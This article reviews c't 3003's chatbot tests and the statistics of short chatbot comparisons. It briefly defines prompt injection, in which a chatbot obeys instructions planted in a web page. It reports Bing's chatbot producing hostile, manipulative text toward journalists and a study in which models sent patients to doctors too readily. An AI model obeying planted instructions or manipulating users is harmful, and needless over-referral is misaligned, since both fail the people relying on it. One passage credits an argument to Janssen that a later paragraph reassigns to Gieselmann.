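# Jan-Keno Janssen's c't 3003 tests of ChatGPT and competing chatbots

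## Who makes the tests, and what a short chatbot test can show

Jan-Keno Janssen is a German technology journalist who presents c't 3003, the YouTube channel of the computer magazine c't. Heise, a family-owned company in Hanover, publishes the magazine and runs the news site heise online. Janssen tests products on camera, including chatbots, which are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in ordinary language. How far a viewer should trust such a video depends partly on who makes and funds it, and partly on basic statistics.

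### The magazine and its channel

c’t first appeared in late 1983 and has come out every two weeks since 1997. For a specialist title it is large. Heise (2026) put its sold circulation in the last quarter of 2025 at 241,655, though that total counts the digital half of 87,939 combined print-and-digital subscriptions as a separate sale. The readership figure in Heise's *AWA 2026* (2026), which comes from a national survey of media use, is 877,000.

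The channel is much younger, and its exact age is uncertain. c't once ran a joke interview set in 2062, *c't 3003 wird 40* ("c't 3003 turns 40"), which would put the channel's start in 2022. But in the same interview the fictional Janssen looks back on only twenty years of making videos, so 2022 is only a plausible guess.

The team has changed over time. Heise's *c't 3003* (2024), a fact sheet for advertisers, lists two video makers, Janssen and Johannes Börnsen. A later, undated page, Heise's *YouTube*, lists Janssen, Lukas Rumpler, Sahin Erengil and Pascal Schewe. According to both, more than 60 c't editors support the channel with their expertise. The channel releases a 10- to 20-minute video every Friday, on anything from the Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) to electric scooters, in a tone that Heise describes as "sometimes silly, but always technically sound". Janssen also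 hosts a weekly podcast, c't 4004, with Christian Lutz-Weicken, according to the podcast directory Rephonic's *ct uplink*. Its episodes run 40 to 70 minutes, and Heise's *The Best Buddies podcast* advertises a video version on the c't 3003 channel.

The audience has grown quickly. The channel had 149,000 subscribers in July 2024, 172,000 in Heise's *Mediadaten 2025* (2025), and 191,000 in Heise's *c’t 3003 Sponsoring* (2025), a fact sheet from June of that year. The undated page lists 234,000 subscribers and about 70,000 views for a typical film in its first four weeks. Heise tells advertisers that the target group is 93% male and that 63% are between 16 and 44, but both figures come from a survey of c’t readers, who may well differ from the channel's viewers.

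Sponsors pay for at least part of the work. Each episode can have one sponsor, who buys either a spot of up to 30 seconds at the start (€6,200 on the undated page) or about 60 seconds with the product in view (€8,200). In 2024 Heise also offered a product placement lasting at least four weeks for €13,500. Sponsors may approve their own segment before the film is released. The terms don't extend that right to the rest of the film, and c’t presents itself as independent of advertisers. But Heise recommends the cheaper package for software and digital services, which include chatbots, so viewers of a chatbot comparison have reason to check who sponsored it.

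### What is under test

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. It breaks its input into small pieces (words or parts of words), calculates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training gradually adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the pieces that actually followed in the training text become more probable. Further training then favours continuations that people find helpful. GPT-4 is a large language model. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a product that combines a model with a chat window, standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and often extra tools such as web search.

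A prompt is the user's question or instruction. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that the chatbot presents as fact. The basic procedure for generating text doesn't check statements against the world, and a false but fluent statement can be a very probable continuation. In *Can you trust AI?*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Laughlin uses "hallucination" for sources that a chatbot has made up, perhaps the most familiar kind.

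A chatbot's maker can change it without changing its name, most drastically by replacing the model. When Which? asked OpenAI to comment on its test, the company replied that its latest default model, GPT-5, was its most accurate yet. Anyone who had tested "ChatGPT" a year earlier had tested a different model. But newer models do not automatically give better answers to the questions patients care about, according to Marvin Kopka, one of the researchers in a study described in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. The researchers gave medical cases to many models, several times over. Nearly all the models sent people to a doctor too readily, and none of the 13 cases that called only for self-treatment was identified correctly by every model in every run.

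Rules about what the chatbot will do can change too. In *ChatGPT*, a news item for the German site Hardwareluxx, Stegmüller reported that the chatbot had begun refusing to write in the style of particular authors, including Hemingway and Dickens. A tester who used such a request as a standard task would have recorded a success before the change and a refusal after it.

Even when nothing else changes, the same prompt can produce different answers, because the chatbot usually picks its next piece of text partly at random.

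Two products did change their names, which can confuse anyone watching older films. Microsoft's Bing Chat became Copilot in November 2023. Google's Bard became Gemini in February 2024. (Google also uses "Gemini" for the models underneath.)

### What a viewer needs to know about a test

Heise wrote its descriptions of c't 3003 for advertisers. They cover length, publishing schedule and price, but contain no rules for testing chatbots, such as who chooses the prompts, how many to use, in which language, whether to repeat them, or whether to test free or paid versions. Viewers have to look for these details in each video.

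A journalist who knows where chatbots tend to make mistakes can honestly choose five prompts that nearly all of them fail, or five that nearly all of them pass. The first set is more entertaining to watch, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter an error.

The language matters because models have generally been trained on far more English than German, and because the answers to many practical questions depend on the country. Laughlin found that chatbots often overlooked differences in the rules between parts of the United Kingdom. A chatbot asked in German about tax or tenancy could similarly confuse the rules of Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

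Repeating a question makes a chatbot test less dependent on luck. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question correctly seven times in ten. A tester who asks it once will record a pass or a fail as though the chatbot always gave that result. If the tester asks three times, all three results will agree in only 37% of cases (0.7³ + 0.3³), so most of the time the tester will at least find out that the chatbot is unreliable on this question.

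*General-purpose AI Tools*, a guide from the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU), notes that using the latest ChatGPT models generally requires a subscription. If a test compares one company's paid chatbot with another's free one, the results partly reflect the difference in price.

The format limits the number of prompts a film can show. After a minute for the sponsor, a film has between 9 and 19 minutes left. If the presenter spends two minutes showing and discussing each prompt, there is time for four to nine. The team can run more off camera, but viewers can't inspect those.

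### Five questions

How much can five questions reveal? Let chatbot A answer 90% of all questions correctly and chatbot B 80%, and let each answer be right or wrong independently of the others. A is then clearly the better product, with half as many errors. The chance that a chatbot with accuracy *p* gets exactly *k* of five questions right is

C(5, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* questions out of five. A perfect score therefore has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, for A and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for B. For a tie, one multiplies the two chatbots' probabilities for each possible score and adds up the products: about 34%. Adding up the combinations in which B scores higher gives about 17%. That leaves 49% for A.

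So the better chatbot wins outright slightly less than half the time, and the worse one wins about one test in six. In those cases the test was too short to measure the difference reliably, even though no one made a mistake.

Assuming independence slightly overstates the role of luck, because both chatbots face the same questions and are likely to fail the same hard ones. In the extreme case, B fails every question that A fails and may fail others, so B can never come out ahead. But the two then tie 59% of the time, and a tie doesn't show the viewer which is better.

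Adding questions helps, but slowly. With 40 questions, still assuming independent answers, B wins about 8% of the time and ties about 6%. A large gap is easier to detect. A wins 97% of five-question tests against a chatbot that is right only 30% of the time. Short tests can therefore expose products that are much worse than their rivals, but they are poor at ranking products that are close.

Short tests can also show that something happens at all. If a chatbot invents a court ruling on camera, that proves it can, whatever a larger sample finds. An earlier example is c't's limited test of SoftRAM95, a program sold as a way to get more out of a computer's memory. After that test, in 1995, the magazine called the program "placebo software", and the German distributor went to court to stop it from saying so. c't settled the dispute with a more extensive test, which confirmed that the program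 did virtually nothing except display misleading figures about the system. SoftRAM95 later disappeared from the German and American markets.

But a chatbot that answers all five questions correctly may still be unreliable. One that is wrong 45% of the time will get all five right about once in twenty attempts. One that is wrong 10% of the time, which is a high error rate for medical or legal advice, will get all five right more often than not.

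All of this treats answers as right or wrong, but much of what people want from a chatbot can't be judged that way. Rawlinson (2026) compared eight chatbots for the magazine APC in *CHATGPT VS THE REST*, using just four tasks: business writing, coding, data analysis and investment advice. A newsletter or a working program gives a reviewer far more to judge than a date does, so four tasks of this kind tell a reviewer more than four quiz questions, though the result depends more on the reviewer's taste. A video can also show plain facts about a product, such as whether it links to its sources or how long it takes to reply, and one careful demonstration is usually enough to establish these.

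### A larger test, by Which?

The Which? investigation of September 2025 gives an idea of what a consumer organisation can do with more people and time. Its testers put 40 common questions to six tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. The questions fell into four groups (money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel), and each group included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The testers worked from a UK location, opened a clean browser for each question and recorded the answers in text and video. Experts, including staff from the organisation's legal and money helplines, then marked every answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility.

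Perplexity came first and Meta AI last. ChatGPT, which almost half of the AI users in a Which? survey used, had the second-lowest score. Google's AI Overviews did slightly better overall than its Gemini, scoring higher on law and health but lower on money and consumer rights.

Laughlin describes five of the questions in detail.

| Question | What went wrong | Tools at fault |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a £25,000 annual Isa allowance (a tax-free savings limit, in fact £20,000) | Accepted the false figure | ChatGPT, Copilot |
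| Rights when broadband is slower than promised | Overlooked that only some providers have signed the speed code | ChatGPT, AI Overviews, Meta AI |
| Rights when a builder does a bad job or keeps a deposit | Advised withholding money | Gemini |
| Compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight | Too favourable to the airlines | All |
| Tax codes and refunds | Linked to expensive refund companies | ChatGPT, Perplexity |

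These five examples can be treated as a short test. ChatGPT has four faults, while Perplexity and Meta AI, the best and worst tools in the full test, tie with two each. On the Isa question alone, Meta AI would have comfortably beaten ChatGPT and Copilot, since it corrected the false figure and suggested what to do with the surplus £5,000. The tally is rough, because Laughlin picked the five for being worrying, and a tool that the article does not criticise on a question did not necessarily answer it well. Still, these real answers illustrate the same point as the arithmetic with invented answers.

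The larger test also has limits. The experts reviewed 228 answers, which is 40 from each of six tools minus the 12 questions for which Google displayed no AI Overview. Each tool therefore gave at most one answer per question, so chance could easily explain the gap between AI Overviews and Gemini, which Laughlin calls slight. Laughlin also does not say whether the testers had switched on ChatGPT's search tool, which OpenAI, in its reply to Which?, recommended for research on consumer products.

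## The chatbot tests of 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Over the next thirteen months it released a stronger model, GPT-4, while Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google responded with Bard. Other c't editors, a heise online reporter and the Associated Press, an American news agency, all wrote about these products. None of them reported what Janssen asked chatbots on c't 3003 in those years, which errors he pointed out or what he concluded, so the opinions below are those of the writers named.

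### ChatGPT in its first months

Jo Bager and Pina Merkert pointed out that the technology behind ChatGPT was older than the product in *ChatGPT & Co.*, a special issue that c't (2023) published after GPT-4 arrived. GPT-3 had existed since 2020, but language models had been complicated to use or accessible only through a programming interface. ChatGPT offered a plain chat window in a browser. More than a million people registered within five days, and at busy times the service answered slowly or turned users away.

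Bager and Merkert looked first at schoolwork. ChatGPT could summarise *Der Schimmelreiter*, a nineteenth-century novella, in seconds. When given a system of linear equations, it explained the working as well as the result. New York's school authority banned the chatbot, arguing that it did not train critical thinking or problem-solving. Heinz-Peter Meidinger, president of the German Teachers' Association, was less worried. He said that pupils had long been able to get help on the internet and that teachers would quickly notice who had done their own work.

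Tasks like these suit a language model. People have written a great deal about a well-known novella, so the training text probably contains many summaries of it. Success on such a task is weak evidence that the model can answer a question on a subject its training text barely covers.

ChatGPT's start page warned of limited knowledge of events after 2021. Hartmut Gieselmann, another c't editor, gave the cut-off as September 2021 and noted that it still applied to GPT-4. An answer can be outdated without being made up. For example, all of such a model's training texts about the reigning British monarch described Elizabeth II, who died in September 2022. A tester who asked for the monarch's name in 2023 and got hers would have found outdated knowledge, which a newer model or a web search can correct.

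Invented facts were harder to deal with. According to Gieselmann, even GPT-4 hallucinated 20 to 30 percent of its statements, and ChatGPT could not support any of them with sources.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI presented its successor, GPT-4, in March 2023, and Hahn (2023) reported the company's own figures for heise online in *OpenAI presents GPT-4*. GPT-4 scored 40 percent higher than GPT-3.5 on factual accuracy and was 82 percent less likely to produce unwanted content. On a simulated American bar exam, it scored in the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. GPT-4 could also take images as input. In OpenAI's example, it suggested dishes when a user supplied a picture of eggs, flour, butter and milk and asked what to make with them.

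If the accuracy figure and Gieselmann's estimate describe similar questions, they can be combined to estimate GPT-3.5's accuracy. If 70 to 80 percent of GPT-4's statements were correct, and that share was 1.4 times GPT-3.5's, then 50 to 57 percent of GPT-3.5's statements were correct.

What a reader notices, though, is usually a whole answer. Take an answer with five factual statements. As with five independent test questions, the chance that all are right is the accuracy raised to the fifth power:

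- for GPT-3.5, between 0.50⁵ and 0.57⁵, or 3% to 6%;
- for GPT-4, between 0.70⁵ and 0.80⁵, or 17% to 33%.

In practice errors cluster, because a model that knows little about a subject will get several things wrong at once, so the true share of flawless answers was probably higher for both models. But the calculation shows how two people could disagree about GPT-4 and both be right. It produced flawless answers several times as often as the older model, but most of its longer answers could still contain a mistake.

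OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new model differed only very slightly from GPT-3.5 in conversation. Hahn noted that GPT-4 still tended to confabulate, or hallucinate. c't also reprinted a chart of OpenAI's own results in nine fields, including history, mathematics, programming and business. GPT-4 was more accurate than earlier versions but remained well short of complete accuracy.

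ChatGPT users had to pay for GPT-4, while the free version still used GPT-3.5. Microsoft announced that its new Bing was already running on GPT-4. Comparing free ChatGPT with Bing therefore meant comparing an older model with a newer one that could also search the web.

### Chatbots that search the web

Web search was meant to fix both outdated knowledge and missing sources. As Gieselmann described it in c't, the language model picks the important search terms out of the user's question, the search engine looks for relevant pages, and the model summarises them. Ideally it also links to the pages so that the user can check the summary.

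The search may return a poor page, and the model cannot reliably recognise when a page is false. The model may also summarise a good page badly. Prompt injection was a new danger, in which someone places instructions in a web page and the model follows them as if they had come from the user.

c't compared seven such search services. Part of its test consisted of about 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a catalogue of more than 800 that researchers at Oxford and OpenAI had developed to measure whether models repeat common human falsehoods. The editors translated the questions into German. This was a sensible choice for German readers, and it may have had a side benefit: a chatbot with web access could in principle find the published English catalogue, answers included, and a translated question makes that less likely. On the other hand, questions about popular misconceptions are traps by design.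 A service that fails a third of them may do much better on train times or recipes.

In his editorial for the issue, Gieselmann wrote that models such as GPT-4, whose knowledge ended in 2021, gave much cleverer answers than some AI search engines with access to the latest information. He called all such results snapshots that could hardly be reproduced, because models and answers kept changing.

Bing's chatbot also sometimes produced hostile or emotional text in long conversations. It compared an Associated Press journalist to Hitler and urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting how many queries a user could make each day.

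### The Associated Press test of Bard

Google opened Bard to its first users in March 2023, though users in the European Union had to wait until July. Within days of the March launch, *Google’s AI-powered Bard is put to the test* (Liedtke, 2023) described several hours of conversation with the chatbot for the Associated Press. Liedtke's prompts ranged from a Shakespearean sonnet to the greatest guitarist of all time.

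Bard made its clearest errors on one of Liedtke's simplest requests, for information about himself. Most of the basics were right, and he suspected that they came from his LinkedIn and Twitter profiles. But the answer described him as a graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, when he had graduated from San Jose State University. It also gave the wrong start to his career, placing him at *The Wall Street Journal* before *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*.

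The likely cause is the way a language model produces a sentence. After the words "he is a graduate of", the probability of each university depends on two things: what usually follows such words in texts about American technology reporters, and what the training text contains about this particular reporter. Suppose Berkeley appears four times as often as San Jose State in texts about such reporters (the figure is invented). The reporter's name then has to favour San Jose State, the correct university, by more than four to one to make it the more probable continuation. A celebrity's name easily does this, because the celebrity's biography appears on thousands of pages. The name of a journalist whose education hardly anyone has written about may barely shift the odds, leaving Berkeley more probable.

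Admitting ignorance would be the right response, but biographies rarely say that the author doesn't know where the subject studied, so this continuation is also improbable unless later training has made it more likely. Bard's errors fit this explanation, since it replaced a less famous university with a more famous one and filled the gaps in his career with three of the country's best-known newspapers.

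A second error shows the role of chance. Liedtke asked Bard for a short story about Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the failed blood-testing company Theranos. At that time Bard displayed three drafts of an answer, so a single prompt could show how its answers varied. One draft stated that the jury had convicted Holmes on every charge of fraud and conspiracy. The jury actually convicted her on four charges, acquitted her on four others and could not agree on three. Another draft gave the four convictions correctly but left out the acquittals. A user who read only one draft might therefore have received a false account or an incomplete one. Some invention was arguably acceptable because Liedtke had asked for a story, but a reader could easily have taken the verdict for fact.

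Liedtke did not comment on another false statement. In a conversation about the British band Wet Leg, Bard wrote that it had been "listening to their debut album a lot lately". Language models don't listen to music. The sentence is what a music fan would probably write at that point, and it came about in the same way as the claim about the degree from Berkeley.

He also liked some things about Bard. It helped find colouring books for adults, and its answer about guitarists covered rock and jazz before making a case for Jimi Hendrix. It often warned that it could make mistakes, as Google had programmed it to. Such a warning is honest but of limited use, because it applies equally to every answer and the user can't tell from it which university to check.

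Bard's output that it was "on par with ChatGPT" is not evidence that Google had caught up, because the same process generated the false biography. Liedtke thought Bard was tamer than the chatbot in Bing. He saw a commercial reason for this, since Google's advertising business depended on its reputation for trustworthiness, whereas Microsoft could take more risks. He did not report asking both chatbots the same factual questions, so his test doesn't show which was more accurate.

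### Could the errors be fixed?

Enthusiasm had cooled by the autumn. In *KI-Praxis*, a second special issue from c't (2023), Gieselmann reported that monthly visits to ChatGPT's website had fallen from 1.8 to 1.5 billion between May and July. He suggested the high error rate as one possible reason. School and university holidays are another, because many pupils and students used the chatbot.

The same issue carried an article on how c't readers had tricked Bard and ChatGPT. Gieselmann pointed to reasoning errors in the simplest counting tasks and to invented court rulings. He thought such mistakes were harder to spot in a chatbot than in a person, because people who are out of their depth tend to stumble over their words, while a chatbot stays fluent even when its facts are wrong.

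Janssen argued that the chatbots made errors because language models are very good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data but poor at abstraction, that is, at drawing a general rule from individual observations. He concluded that more data, more training and faster computers would not remove the errors, and he saw no solution in sight.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 already gave some reason to doubt this, since the new model made considerably fewer factual errors, though it still made some. Later models also became far better at counting and abstract reasoning than one would expect from Gieselmann's argument. His practical advice to plan for mistakes when using a chatbot held up better, as factual errors were still common when Which? ran its test two years later.

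Another approach was to give the model better tools. In March 2023, OpenAI had introduced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT pass part of a task to an outside service. Arithmetic was an obvious use for them, because a language model that predicts the digits of a product can produce a wrong number that looks right, while a program such as Wolfram Alpha calculates it. The model then only has to recognise that a calculation is needed, send it correctly and report the result.

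More than 1,000 plug-ins were available by the time Bager and his colleague Andrea Trinkwalder reviewed them for c't. They came with the $20-a-month Plus subscription and worked only with GPT-4. Users had to switch them on in the settings, then choose among separate modes for the plain model, web search, plug-ins and other tools. OpenAI's own tool for writing and running Python code did not work with the outside plug-ins. Bager and Trinkwalder liked the idea of a chatbot that could book a table at a favourite restaurant, but they found the plug-ins full of early faults and needlessly awkward to use.

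## The chatbot tests from 2024 to December 2026

GPT-4 was the leading model in 2023. It gained a serious rival in March 2024, when the American company Anthropic released Claude 3. In late 2025 Janssen reacted strongly to Google's Gemini 3, according to the notes to a podcast episode. Those notes, an American newsletter and a comparison site are the main sources for these years, and none of them documents a chatbot test on c't 3003. It is therefore unclear how his tasks changed and which subscription he advised viewers to buy.

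### Claude 3 against GPT-4

Claude 3 came in three versions, of which Opus was the most capable and most expensive. Anthropic published results in which Opus narrowly beat GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra on a range of standard tests. Within days, the journalist Timothy B. Lee checked the company's claims in Understanding AI's *Claude 3* by giving Claude the same sequence of challenges he had given Gemini a couple of weeks earlier.

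Gemini had lagged behind GPT-4 Turbo in several ways. Claude did better than GPT-4 on some challenges and worse on others, and Lee found the two too similar to pick a winner. He thought the tie was newsworthy because OpenAI had indisputably had the best model until then.

One of Anthropic's figures came from Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. Claude 3 answered 86.8% correctly, GPT-4 86.4% and Gemini 1.0 Ultra 83.7%. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the standard error of each score is

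√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≈ √(0.87 × 0.13/14,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points,

and that of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.4. Claude's lead over GPT-4 is no larger than that, so it could easily be luck. The lead over Gemini, 3.1 points, is almost eight times as large. (All the models faced the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this.)

Lee's much smaller test also put Claude and GPT-4 level, with Gemini behind. The agreement on Gemini is a little surprising, because a handful of right-or-wrong questions would hardly ever reveal a gap as small as the 2.7 points between Gemini and GPT-4 on the exam. Either Lee was lucky, or his challenges exposed weaknesses that multiple-choice questions miss.

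Reusing the challenges was a good idea because Claude could not beat Gemini just by getting easier ones. The method becomes less useful over the years, though, because published tasks can end up in the training text of later models, and a task that every chatbot passes no longer shows which is better. A channel that wants to compare this year's chatbots with last year's has to keep some old tasks and add harder ones.

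### Janssen on Gemini 3

Janssen's podcast with Lutz-Weicken is billed in Rephonic's *c't 4004* as a review of the week's technology news at worst and "magic" at best. According to the notes to the second episode, "Keno" was impressed and frightened by Gemini 3, which Google had released in November 2025. The model could, according to the same notes, produce depth-psychological analyses (accounts of a person's unconscious motives) from very little material.

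They give no prompt and no answer, so it is hard to tell how much the model had worked out. Psychological analysis is also unusually easy to misjudge in a chatbot test. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality sketch, telling them that each sketch was individual, and they rated it as highly accurate. A chatbot that writes fluent, flattering and slightly vague prose could impress the person it describes in the same way.

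In a simple check, the chatbot writes analyses of four people, and each person tries to pick out their own from the unlabelled texts. Someone who guesses will be right a quarter of the time. If ten people each do this with a separate set of four texts, the chance that six or more succeed by guessing is about 2%. Six or more correct picks would be good evidence that the analyses contained something specific to their subjects, provided that names, jobs or other plain facts didn't give them away. This would not show that the claims about unconscious motives were true.

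If the analyses were accurate, they would be frightening as well as impressive, because anyone with access to another person's writing could request a profile of that person without their knowledge. It is unclear from the notes whether this was what worried Janssen.

Hartmut Gieselmann argued in 2023 that more data, more training and faster computers would not remove language models' errors. The account of that argument above attributes it to Janssen by mistake. Janssen's astonishment at Gemini 3 two years later therefore does not show that he changed his mind, and it does not imply any view about how often the model gets facts wrong.

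The same episode had a "take of the week" that the dead internet theory was "unfortunately really true". The usual form of the theory is that bots now produce most online content. The take is not attributed to either host in the notes. Image generators described as creepy in the notes were a topic in the last episode of 2025.

The podcast continued into 2026. Apple Podcasts' *Technologie*, a chart page from May of that year, ranks c't 4004 third among technology podcasts. It also lists an episode 22, apparently from the same show, about Meta and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types). The episode's only description is that Keno is back in Germany. It runs almost two hours, far longer than the 40 to 70 minutes that Heise advertises, so it may include opinions about chatbots that aren't in the written notes.

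### What a subscription includes

In 2023, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month and gave access to GPT-4. In August 2026 it still cost $20, but Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von KI-Chatbots* ("comparison of AI chatbots") listed GPT-5.6 Sol as its model. Advice for or against subscribing can therefore go out of date even when the name and price stay the same.

Artificial Analysis scores the model's intelligence separately from the product's features. The comparison covers accepted file types, media generation, memory, tools, connections to other services, and privacy. This separation is useful to a buyer because two chatbots with equally good models may differ in whether they can read a spreadsheet.

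The intelligence score is for GPT-5.6 Sol at its "max" setting, so a subscriber who uses a lower setting may get worse answers. Artificial Analysis uses AI to collect some of its results, so it makes sense to check an important feature with the chatbot's maker before paying.

The comparison covers only chatbots that answer questions or carry out clearly defined tasks. It excludes agents, which work independently on longer jobs and need a different kind of test. A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent can delete a file or send a message before the user notices the mistake. A tester would therefore have to check the agent's actions along the way as well as the finished work.
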